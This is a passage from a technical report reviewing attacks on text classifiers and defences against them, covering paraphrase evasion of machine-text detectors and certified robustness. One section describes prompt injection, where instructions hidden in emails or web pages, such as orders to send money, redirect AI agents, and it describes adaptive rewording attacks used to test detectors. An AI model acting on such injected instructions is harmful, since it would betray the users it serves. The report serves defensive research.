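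The attacker in these tests could read both the detector's and the classifier's confidence scores, which few websites would show to someone posting a comment. (UAPAD gives no score, so Rusert had to approximate one.) But the attacker doesn't need every post to succeed. When real attacks are rare, most alarms are already false, and a modest number of planted false alarms would add to the moderators' work.

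Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts barely helped. When Rusert then repeated the attack on film reviews, the share of texts that WDR correctly did not flag rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa and from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

A simpler remedy worked better. It ignores the detector's alarm when the classifier's confidence is high, on the grounds that ordinary attacks leave that confidence low and RedHerring doesn't. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring news items rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS's adversarial examples it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

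The confidence check would miss attacks like those in the RDE tests, where the attacker kept changing words until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. The check would overrule the detector on such a text, even if the detector had correctly flagged it. Rusert tested the check only against PWWS, which stops at the first wrong label. A defender who wants protection from both kinds of attacker can't rely on low confidence as the sign of an attack.

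### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that any detector robust up to a distance $d$ can be turned into a classifier robust up to $d/2$, although the classifier may be extremely slow. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to classification than it seems. It seems easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the correct label.

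"Detector" here means the whole system, which either labels a text or rejects it. It is robust on a text up to distance $d$ if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $d$. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

Distance can be the number of words that differ between two texts. Suppose a detector is robust to four swaps on the review "The film is funny, warm and clever". An attacker makes two swaps and submits "The movie is amusing, warm and clever". The new classifier works as follows:

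1. Run the detector on the submitted text. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the text, go through every version within two swaps of the submitted text until the detector accepts one, and return that version's label.

In step 1, any label must be correct, because the submitted text is only two swaps from the original. In step 2, the search is certain to find something, because the original review is itself within two swaps and the detector accepts it. The search may find another version first, such as "The movie is amusing, tender and smart". But that version can't be more than four swaps from the original. If $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ the submitted text and $x'$ the version found, then

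$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq 2 + 2 = 4.$$

The detector is robust to four swaps, so it must either reject this version or label it correctly. It didn't reject this version, so the label is correct. The argument applies to each text separately, so if the detector is robust on 90% of texts at four swaps, the classifier is robust on at least 90% of texts at two swaps.

The search makes the classifier slow. A 20-word text with 50 possible replacements for each word has 476,001 versions within two swaps, including the original, and the classifier might have to run the detector on all of them. A 200-word review with as many replacements per word has more than $10^{33}$ versions within ten swaps.

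Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to two swaps can be turned into a detector robust to four. The detector rejects a text if any version within two swaps would get a different label. If an attacker makes four swaps, some text lies two swaps from both the original and the altered version. The classifier, being robust to two swaps, must label that text correctly, so the detector can't accept the altered version with a wrong label. This proof needs an even number of swaps, because an odd number has no exact halfway point. The detector also rejects unaltered texts on which the classifier isn't robust, which can make it much less useful on ordinary input.

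Tramèr argues that a claim about detection should be as surprising as the claim about classification it implies, even if the implied classifier is too slow to use. His reason is that researchers know of no way to gain robustness just by using more computation when a classifier runs. The limit seems to be the amount of training data, which the construction doesn't increase. He applied this check to 14 published image detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known, though none of their designers had claimed such an advance. Later attacks had completely broken many of these detectors.

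### Swaps are a distance, but similarity scores aren't

The proof depends on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two texts is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The number of differing words satisfies this rule, but the cosine scores that most text attacks use do not. Suppose three texts have vectors at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, the first text is 0.134 from the second, and the second is 0.134 from the third. These distances add up to 0.268, but the first text is 0.5 from the third, nearly twice as far. So a detector that is robust up to a distance of 0.268 would guarantee nothing about a version that the classifier might find in its search.

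Using the angle itself would solve this problem, because angles obey the rule. But text attacks usually add other conditions, such as matching parts of speech or choosing words from a synonym list, and these can also break the proof. For example, a list may give "amusing" as a synonym for "funny" and "entertaining" as a synonym for "amusing", but not "entertaining" as a synonym for "funny". The search could then reach a text that the detector's guarantee doesn't cover. A list may also allow a swap in only one direction, so that the search can't get back to the original. Counting the steps between words, with every step allowed in both directions, restores a true distance, but some words a few steps apart won't mean the same thing.

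Human judgements of meaning don't behave like a distance either, because two small changes may each be acceptable while their combination is not. The theorem therefore applies only if the defender states a limit that is a real distance, such as at most four swaps from fixed groups of synonyms. It doesn't show that detecting every meaning-preserving attack is as hard as classifying the altered texts correctly.

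Most tests of text detectors report an AUC or a detection rate against particular attacks, rather than the share of texts on which no allowed change could succeed. Still, the results for RS&V call for the suspicion that Tramèr recommends. RS&V returns the voted label whether or not it raises an alarm, so it already acts as a classifier, and under the joint TextFooler attack it kept 85.0% accuracy without any extra training. The best adversarially trained model in Li and colleagues' comparison kept 51.5% on the same kind of news items. RS&V would be a major advance in robust classification, as well as a good detector, if its score held up against an attack that averaged out its randomness.

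## Do the defences hold when whole sentences are rewritten?

Most of the defences so far are designed for attacks that replace individual words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. DNE searches among the listed synonyms of each word, FGWS replaces rare words, and GPS masks words one at a time. An attacker who rewrites whole sentences isn't limited to word substitutions. "The film is funny, warm and clever" could become "You'll laugh, and you'll leave the cinema feeling both charmed and impressed", which shares only "the" and "and" with the original. Replacing words with listed synonyms wouldn't turn one sentence into the other, and the new sentence is fluent, so it contains few odd words for a detector to find.

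Training on altered word vectors also doesn't cover rewritten sentences. Methods such as PGD add a matrix of changes $\delta$ to a matrix $X$ that has one row per word. Because $\delta$ has the same shape as $X$, adding it can't change the number of words, so it can't turn the original seven-word sentence into the twelve-word rewrite. Such training could help against rewriting only if the resistance it builds carries over to texts it didn't cover.

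In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026), paraphrasing changed texts more than replacing words with synonyms did. The researchers paraphrased texts with DIPPER, a language model that reorders, merges and splits sentences. They scored each altered text by how many three-letter sequences it shared with the original, where 1 means that the two are the same. Paraphrased texts scored 0.50, while texts with about a fifth of their words replaced by synonyms scored 0.69. A simple clean-up program exactly restored 97% of the texts that the researchers had filled with invisible characters, but none of the paraphrased ones.

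How often a rewrite fools a classifier depends on the rewriting method. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several rewriting methods on an undefended classifier of machine-written text. Translating texts into another language and back fooled it only 2.4% of the time, while a second method succeeded 36.5% of the time and the paraphraser DIPPER 70.6%. If a classifier resists one paraphraser, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will resist others.

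### Training classifiers of machine-written text

Much of the research on rewriting concerns AI detectors, which judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In this report's terms, they are ordinary classifiers with two labels, "human" and "machine". A paraphrase of a machine-written text is still machine-written, so its correct label stays the same even if its meaning changes. But paraphrasing may remove the evidence for that label, because it changes how the text is written, which is mostly what these classifiers judge.

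Li, Zhang and colleagues' defence, GREATER, trains an attacker and a classifier together. The attacker alters only machine-written texts, and it works on single words:

1. It uses a second model, whose gradients it can see, to estimate which words matter most.
2. It shifts the vectors of those words in a direction that changes the second model's output, and turns the shifted vectors back into real words of the same part of speech.
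3. It substitutes these words one by one, querying the classifier each time, until the label changes to "human" or it runs out of words. If it succeeds, it restores any original words that it didn't need to change.
4. The classifier trains on the original and altered texts, with "machine" as the correct label for both.

The attacker and the classifier both keep improving during training, so the classifier trains on easy examples first and harder ones later. Li, Zhang and colleagues used 8,000 training texts and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT. The table shows how often four attacks made a machine-written text pass as human-written. "Mixed edits" are lookalike characters, invisible characters and changed capitals.

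| Defence | DIPPER paraphrase | Mixed edits | TextFooler | GREATER's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 34.7% | 72.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered word vectors (VAT) | 68.0% | 33.2% | 69.3% | 89.3% |
| Altered word vectors (TAVAT) | 65.9% | 37.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Training on mixed edits | 54.7% | 4.6% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Training on paraphrases | 6.3% | 32.3% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| RADAR | 2.1% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
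| OUTFOX | 15.0% | 11.3% | – | – |
| GREATER | 3.5% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 46.1% |

GREATER's 3.5% is striking because its training included no paraphrases. RADAR did slightly better, but it was trained against a paraphraser. OUTFOX uses a large language model to label the text, with examples of attacked texts in the prompt, instead of training a classifier.

Training on altered word vectors barely helped against paraphrasing, as we might expect, since the change $\delta$ to the vectors doesn't match what a rewrite does. Adding paraphrases to the training data worked well against paraphrases but hardly at all against the other attacks in the table. Training on mixed edits had the same narrow effect.

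The last column is less reassuring because the attack there still succeeded 46.1% of the time, even though GREATER's classifier had trained against it. The attack did need 191 queries per text, up from 63 without a defence. It queries the classifier to find weaknesses, whereas DIPPER paraphrases the text without querying the classifier. All the attacks in the study that query the classifier replace individual words. The study therefore tested GREATER on rewriting it had not trained against, but not against an attacker who produces many rewrites and uses the classifier's answers to choose between them.

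GREATER's training also uses label smoothing, which discourages a model from being fully confident. Underconfidence can hide the changes in probability that guide TextFooler, so the 6.1% in the table needs the calibration check that Raina and colleagues recommend. The paraphrase result doesn't need this check because DIPPER doesn't use the classifier's probabilities.

The choice of model also matters. With the large version of XLM-RoBERTa, GREATER reduced the success rate of paraphrasing from 82.0% to 1.7%. With two versions of ALBERT, a much smaller model, paraphrasing still succeeded 35.6% and 43.4% of the time.

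Some of the altered texts are also poor. In one example, an article about the Battle of Amiens becomes one about the "Exam of Amiens", fought during "World Part I". The attack's average sentence-similarity score is still 0.95. The altered article is still machine-written, so the classifier's error is real, but the text is unusable for anyone who wanted to publish it.

*Learning from Dictionary* (Li, Zhou and Xie, 2026) extends the approach to several languages with TASTE, whose attacker uses translation dictionaries to replace words with their equivalents in other languages. An extra loss term encourages the classifier to represent texts the same way in every language, so that it also works on languages missing from its training data. Across nine languages and eight types of attack, TASTE raised the average F1 by 0.064 over earlier classifiers and lowered the average attack success rate by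 3.8%. Like GREATER, TASTE trains on word replacements, and an average over eight attacks doesn't show how well it resists sentence rewriting.

### Catching rewrites without accusing people

An attack success rate counts only machine-written texts that pass as human, so every attack would have a success rate of zero against a classifier that labelled all texts "machine". GREATER's main results don't include the false alarm rate, the share of human-written texts that the classifier labels "machine". That rate could be high, because GREATER alters only machine-written texts in training, and the classifier might learn to treat any sign of alteration as a sign of machine writing.

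In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) control for false alarms by setting each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, because a false accusation can seriously harm a student. Their base model, ModernBERT, caught 94.3% of unaltered machine-written texts. After they trained it on texts altered in about twenty ways, including paraphrasing, it caught only 51.2% of paraphrased texts and 48.8% of texts that combined paraphrasing with other changes to whole sentences. It did better against most changes to letters and words.

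The paper concludes that ordinary adversarial training fails against attacks that preserve meaning. This slightly overstates the result, because the paper doesn't report how ModernBERT would do on the same paraphrases without adversarial training. If it caught only 20% of them, adversarial training would have helped a great deal. The results do show that a model can train on paraphrases and still miss about half of them.

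This result seems to conflict with Li, Zhang and colleagues' study, where only 6.3% of paraphrased texts got through after paraphrase training. The two studies used different data, models and mixtures of attacks, but the threshold probably explains part of the difference. Teja and colleagues' adversarially trained model caught 51.2% of the paraphrases at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 69.5% at a rate of 5%.

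Their own method, PIFE (perturbation-invariant feature engineering), converts a text into a standard form and then measures how much the conversion changed the text, using scores such as the number of edited characters, vocabulary overlap and sentence-vector similarity. The classifier receives these scores along with the text. PIFE caught 85.4% of paraphrased texts and 82.6% of those with combined changes, at the same 1% false alarm rate.

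It isn't clear why this works for paraphrases. When an attacker replaces a letter with a lookalike, the conversion can restore the usual letter, and the change reveals the attack. But a fluent paraphrase contains nothing obvious to correct. Shill and Nandi's clean-up program, which is simpler than PIFE's, left paraphrased texts exactly as far from their originals as before. Teja and colleagues don't test which of PIFE's scores produces the gain.

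The test set is also small. It should contain about 109 human texts, a tenth of the 1,087 in the dataset, so a 1% false alarm rate allows only one false alarm. One unusual human text could move the threshold and change every detection rate in the paper. Teja and colleagues also haven't tested PIFE against an adaptive attack that learns to keep PIFE's scores low, which they leave for future work.

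Shill and Nandi ran a larger test with nine existing classifiers and 1,440 human texts, half of which they used to set the thresholds. Unlike most researchers, they altered the human texts the same way as the machine-written ones. The table shows results for five of the classifiers at a false alarm rate of about 1% on unaltered text. The first three measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and the other two are trained classifiers.

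| Classifier | Unaltered machine text caught | After DIPPER | After synonym swaps | Paraphrased human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% | 20% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 3% |
| RoBERTa | 23% | 19% | 17% | 7% |

Paraphrasing lowered the detection rate of all nine classifiers, but synonym swaps lowered it more for seven of them. A likely reason is that the paraphrasing tool, DIPPER, is itself a language model, so its output is predictable and still looks machine-written. Synonym swaps replace predictable words with less likely ones, which makes a classifier such as Binoculars more likely to label the text as human.

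For five of the nine classifiers, paraphrasing raised the AUC even as it lowered the detection rate. For Binoculars, the AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that human texts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 8, and that the threshold is 8. Five machine-written texts score 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, so the classifier catches three of them. Their AUC is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1}{5} = 0.75.$$

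If paraphrasing moves all five scores to 7, the AUC rises to 0.875, but the classifier catches none of the five texts. Reporting only the AUC would make it look as if the attack had helped the classifier.

RADAR's results show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Paraphrasing lowered its detection rate by only an eighth, but at this threshold it caught only about a quarter of machine-written texts before they were paraphrased. On a second dataset, it wrongly flagged 37% of human texts that had been translated into another language and back. This is consistent with the concern that a classifier trained against a paraphraser may learn to recognise rewriting in general, although RADAR flagged only 3% of the human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased.

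People could disagree about whether these are all false alarms, because a person wrote the original but a machine chose the final wording. A teacher might want to know that, and a student who had used a translation program might reasonably object to being accused of cheating.

Shill and Nandi conclude that a single pass through the paraphraser DIPPER no longer hides most machine-written text, but they stress that this doesn't apply to paraphrasers built for evasion. They cite StealthRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning to evade several classifiers at once and reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Of all the results on machine-written text, this one is the closest to an adaptive rewriting attack and by far the worst for the defenders.

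### Combining classifiers or undoing the rewrite

A defender could combine classifiers that rely on different evidence, in the hope that a rewrite won't fool them all. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, tried this with Binoculars, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model and five simple measurements, such as average word length and variation in sentence length. None of the three had been trained on altered text. The researchers tested them on 201 human texts and 201 machine-written texts that had been run through GPTinf, a commercial tool marketed as a way to evade AI detectors.

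| Classifier | F1 before | F1 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Five measurements | 0.721 | 0.668 |

The combination scored highest both before and after the attack, but its lead over the best single method shrank from about five points to less than half a point. After the attack, it scored barely above the 0.667 that a classifier would get by labelling every text "machine".

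The size of the fall is less certain, because the scores in the first column seem to come from the full test set of about 73,000 texts. Part of the fall may therefore come from a different mix of human and machine-written texts. Shportko and Verbitsky write that RoBERTa showed "almost no degradation", but in their figures it lost ten points.

Another idea is to reverse the paraphrase before classifying the text. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews trained a language model to do this in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2025). Their system first checks whether a text looks paraphrased and, if it does, reconstructs a possible original for the classifier to classify. On a mixture of human texts, paraphrased human texts and paraphrased machine-written texts from Reddit, the system raised the AUC of an older OpenAI classifier from 0.56 to 0.79. In three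 tests with Binoculars, the gains were between 0.05 and 0.12. The first step matters a good deal, since with a cruder way of spotting paraphrases, the AUC of Binoculars fell from 0.92 to 0.86 in one of those tests.

Shill and Nandi tried a similar-sounding defence and got the opposite result. They paraphrased every incoming text five more times and classified the paraphrases. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 on attacked ones. The extra paraphrasing replaced the original's style with the paraphraser's, just as the attacker's paraphrasing does, and was not designed to recover the original text.

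### Rewritten instructions to AI agents

Rewriting may be easier to resist when the label depends on a text's content. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) studied one such task in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, often read web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction there, such as an order to send money. The defence is a classifier that labels each sentence "malicious" or "benign" and removes the malicious ones before the agent reads the text.

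Whether an instruction is malicious depends on what the user asked for. "Please pay the deposit today" is normal in an email about a flat if the user has asked the agent to settle its bills, but suspicious in a restaurant review. The classifier, called CAD, therefore represents sentence $s_j$ by two vectors placed end to end:

$$x_j = \big[\, \phi(s_j), \;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j}) \,\big]$$

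Here $\phi$ is a fixed encoder that turns text into a vector, $q$ is the user's request, $s$ is the whole document, and $s_{-j}$ is the document without the sentence. The second vector measures how much the sentence changes the meaning of the surrounding text.

Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of adversarial training. One shifts the numbers in $x_j$ by up to a fixed amount each, in the direction that raises the loss. This is cheap, and it covers every small change in the features, including many that no sentence could produce. The other asks a language model to paraphrase the malicious instructions. It costs more and covers only the paraphrases that the model happens to write, but all of them are real text. In both cases, the total loss is

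$$\alpha \, L_{\text{altered}} + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{original}},$$

so the defender can raise $\alpha$ to give the altered examples more weight.

The tests used a fixed attack, which inserts a standard instruction, and an adaptive attack, AutoDojo, which keeps rewording the instruction and trying it on the defended agent. An attack counts as a success only if the agent does what the attacker wanted, which is a stricter check on meaning than any similarity score. The table shows the attack success rates on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, before any adversarial training.

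| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% |

PIGuard and CAD both looked perfect against the fixed attack and differed only against the adaptive one, AutoDojo. However, AutoDojo did less well than the fixed attack against PromptLocate and against an agent with no defence, so it does not represent the worst case. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, and CAD's 8.0% may therefore underestimate the risk.

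Adversarial training made CAD harder to attack. On AgentDojo, it could reduce the adaptive attack's success rate to zero, with a modest drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. Training on shifted features and training on paraphrases gave almost the same results, though the agent usually completed somewhat more tasks with paraphrases. Neither kind of training included AutoDojo's attacks, so the results are evidence that adversarial training protects against unseen, adaptive rewriting.

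Shifted features worked here, while altered word vectors had barely helped against DIPPER, probably in part because the two methods make their changes in different places. VAT and TAVAT alter the vector of each word as it enters the model, but a rewrite has different words in a different order. CAD alters a vector that represents the whole sentence. This kind of encoder should give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, however different their wording, so a small region around one sentence's vector is likely to include many of its paraphrases. The difference in task probably matters too. An order to send money keeps its meaning when it is reworded, but paraphrasing an essay may remove the habits of style that made it detectable.

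The gains from adversarial training varied by task. In banking and workplace chat, it made attacks much less successful with little or no loss of usefulness. In tasks involving the software site GitHub, it reduced attacks only modestly and made the agent considerably less useful. Liu and colleagues based their training data on examples from banking, chat and travel, which may be why the training helped most in banking and chat.

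### Rewritten claims and fact-checking systems

Misinformation classifiers also judge what a text says, but attacks on them have been more effective. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four systems that look up evidence for a claim and then label it true or false. A language model rewrote each claim, and a second model revised the first model's instructions after each failure. The attacker saw only the final label and could try at most ten versions of each claim. HQA-Attack, a word-substitution attack that also uses only the final label, needed an average of 284 queries per text in Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests.

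The attack succeeded on 20.0% to 40.3% of claims against the three modern systems, which use large language models, and on 97.0% against an older one. Without the second model's revisions, it still succeeded on 14.6% to 35.9% of claims against the modern systems, so they are vulnerable to ordinary rewriting.

Attacks that replace words or letters, such as TextFooler, succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims in the modern systems. The comparison favours rewriting, though, because these attacks need probabilities, which the systems don't reveal. Bethany and colleagues therefore had to run them against substitute models, an approach that had already proved weak in Jin and colleagues' tests. The low figures show that word swaps are a poor choice for an attacker who sees only labels and has ten attempts, but the modern systems might still be vulnerable to a word-substitution attack aimed directly at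 them.

A more serious question is whether the rewritten claims kept their meaning. Bethany and colleagues required every rewrite to pass automatic checks for similarity to the original, an unchanged central assertion and fluency. The check on the central assertion is stricter than the similarity scores that word-substitution attacks rely on. But the claims that Fazla and colleagues altered also scored well on automatic checks, and most of the ones that people read had changed in meaning. If some of Bethany and colleagues' rewrites also changed in meaning, the systems may have been right about them.

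None of the published success rates above was measured against a system that defends against rewriting. Bethany and colleagues then built a defence that simplifies incoming claims, which reduced the attack's success by up to 65.2%. They designed it around patterns they had found in their own successful rewrites, so it defends against a known attack, much like training on DIPPER's paraphrases. An attacker who learned of it could look for other patterns.

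### Signals outside the text

A rewrite can change anything in a text, so some defenders look for evidence that the attacker can't reach by editing. One proposal for machine-written text is to store everything a language model generates, then search the store for a passage with the same meaning as the suspicious text. Teja and colleagues recommend this for paraphrases, which by definition keep the meaning that the search relies on. But it works only if the company behind the model keeps the store and allows searches, and an attacker can run an open model without keeping records.

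A fact-checking system must also search for evidence by meaning rather than by wording. The older system in Bethany and colleagues' study searches a fixed collection by matching words, and rewriting the claim defeated it almost every time. Although the evidence came from outside the claim, the claim's wording still determined which evidence the system found.

Classifiers that use behaviour depend less on wording. In a June 2026 study of bots, the AUC of a text-only classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785 under attack, while a classifier that used behaviour stayed at 0.981. The attack matched surface statistics of the writing rather than fully paraphrasing it, so a thorough rewrite might have hurt the text classifier more. Rewriting alone shouldn't affect a classifier that ignores the text, although bot operators could also try to change their bots' behaviour.

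## What can be guaranteed, and at what price?

Testing can show that a classifier is fragile but can't prove that it is robust, because no test can try every version of a text. A review in which 20 words each have eight alternatives has $9^{20}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, versions, counting the original. Checking a million versions a second would take about 385,000 years. The film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) have a median of $10^{31}$ versions.

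Certified robustness means having a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's label for a text, rather than searching for attacks that alter it. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. No attack that stays within the set can push accuracy below that figure.

### Putting a box around each word

Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, and let the attacker change every word at once. Their method, interval bound propagation, has three steps:

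1. For each word, take the vectors of the word and its substitutes, and record the lowest and highest value of each number in them. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could produce from inputs anywhere in the boxes. Do the same for every later layer.
3. Check the range of the final output. If the correct label wins even at the worst end, no combination of substitutes can change it.

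Suppose a scorer represents each word in the review "good film" as a vector of two numbers. It adds up the first numbers, subtracts the second numbers and adds 0.5. It labels the review positive if the result is above zero.

| Word | First number | Second number | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| great | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| fine | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
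| movie | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The box for "good", "great" and "fine" runs from 1.0 to 2.5 in the first number and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second. Its lowest possible contribution to the score is $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$. For "film" and "movie" the lowest is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. The score therefore can't fall below $0 - 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$, which certifies all six versions of the review as positive.

The actual minimum score is 1.2, for "fine film". The bound is lower because the box includes the point (1.0, 1.0), which combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "great" and doesn't correspond to any word. Without the added 0.5, the bound would be −0.1 and the method would give no certificate, even though every version would still score at least 0.7. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists.

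In a deep network, this slack can grow from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues deal with it by training the network to have useful bounds. They minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\, L + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss that the bounds allow, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. The boxes start at zero size and grow during training. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit them more tightly. Without that step, certified accuracy never passed 52.2% on the reviews used for development. Region-based training also works with the area around a word's synonyms, but it trains only on the points that its search finds.

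A simpler approach is to give neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping them changes nothing. Jia and colleagues found that, because neighbours form chains, this would give the same vector to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### What the boxes gained and cost

The table shows results for 1,000 long film reviews. The classifier is a fairly small convolutional network that processes short runs of neighbouring words, and the attacker uses a genetic algorithm.

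| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews on which no allowed substitution succeeds lies between the two columns, since the attack may miss adversarial examples and the bounds may fail to certify reviews that have none. The columns differ by only 0.8 points for the network trained with interval bounds, but for the augmented network the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Augmentation here adds four random rewordings of each review, which is weaker than adding successful attacks.

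Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. By the same calculation as for adversarial training, losing 8 points to gain 67 raises overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of the reviews are attacks. On a task of judging how two sentences relate, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and accuracy under attack rose from 40.5% to 75.0%. Augmentation reached 68.5% under attack on that task, so the stricter training added much less than it did on reviews. The attacker could change only one of the two sentences, and augmentation works better when there are fewer combinations to cover.

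The certified film-review network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower score than the ordinary network achieved on new reviews. Making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help. Training took two to four times as long as usual. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

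Network size is the harder problem for interval bounds, because they require a calculation for every operation in the network and become looser as networks get deeper. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe the approach as hard to scale to models like BERT.

### Counting votes instead

Randomised smoothing doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. An attacked text and its original produce many of the same copies, so each label's share of the votes can't differ much between them. A large enough winning margin therefore guarantees that the label stays the same.

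Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing each word with a random choice from a set of up to 100 related words. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, its random set may change slightly. Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of the set for word $i$ that survives any allowed swap. If the attacker can change every word, each label's vote share can move by at most

$$s = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

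The leading label may lose $s$ while the runner-up gains $s$, so the text has a certificate if the lead is more than $2s$.

Suppose three words in a text have synonyms, and a swap leaves at least 95% of each random set unchanged. Then $s = 1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143$, and the leader needs a margin of more than 28.5 percentage points. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, but 60% to 40% isn't. With ten such words, $s$ rises to 0.401, and the leader needs just over 90% of the votes.

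Larger random sets overlap more but also damage the text more. The table shows how this affected a convolutional network on long film reviews.

| Largest random set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT as the classifier, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on the film reviews, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on the smaller network. The results depend heavily on the task. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy with the convolutional network was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

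### Masking words

SAFER's proof covers only word swaps listed in its synonym table. RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, needs no table. It hides a random share of the words in each of several copies of the text and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on those copies. It then certifies how many words an attacker can change without changing the result, even if the changes include misspellings.

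The argument is easiest to follow with a 40-word text of which each copy shows four words. If an attacker changes $d$ words, some copies show none of them. Those copies are identical to copies of the original and get the same label. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{40-d}{4} \Big/ \binom{40}{4}.$$

In the worst case, all of those copies switch away from the correct label. Suppose the correct label starts with 80% of the votes.

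| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word | Lowest possible vote for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 44.5% |

The correct label keeps a majority after any three changes, so the text has a certificate for three words.

Masking more words strengthens the certificate but leaves less text for the classifier to use. On news items, Zeng and colleagues report that masking 90% of the words certified at least half the texts against changes to five words, with a clean accuracy of 91.1%. Masking 40% raised clean accuracy to 96.2% but reduced the certificate to one word. For one-sentence film reviews, the best certificate covered two words, and clean accuracy fell by about ten points. Masking 90% of the words in these reviews reduced accuracy to 49.6%, because a review's verdict may depend on a single word such as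 "love".

These certificates are less secure than they look. Zeng and colleagues reason that a copy can switch away from the correct label only if it originally voted for it. They therefore multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of correct original votes among copies that show a changed position. This step is valid, but they approximate $\beta$ by the correct label's overall vote share, and they checked that approximation on randomly chosen positions. An attacker picks the words that matter most, and copies showing those words probably vote correctly more often than average, so the approximation is probably too low. In the example above, it would certify four words, while the strict argument supports only three.

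The published counts also seem to be one too high. With 40% of the words masked, each word is visible in 60% of the copies. Under Zeng and colleagues' own rule, changing one word could then leave the correct label with as little as 40% of the votes, so not even one word can be certified, but their table lists one. Their pseudocode starts at zero, adds one each time the rule holds, and returns the first number for which it fails. If their program did the same, the count for news should be four words instead of five.

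### The cost of sampling

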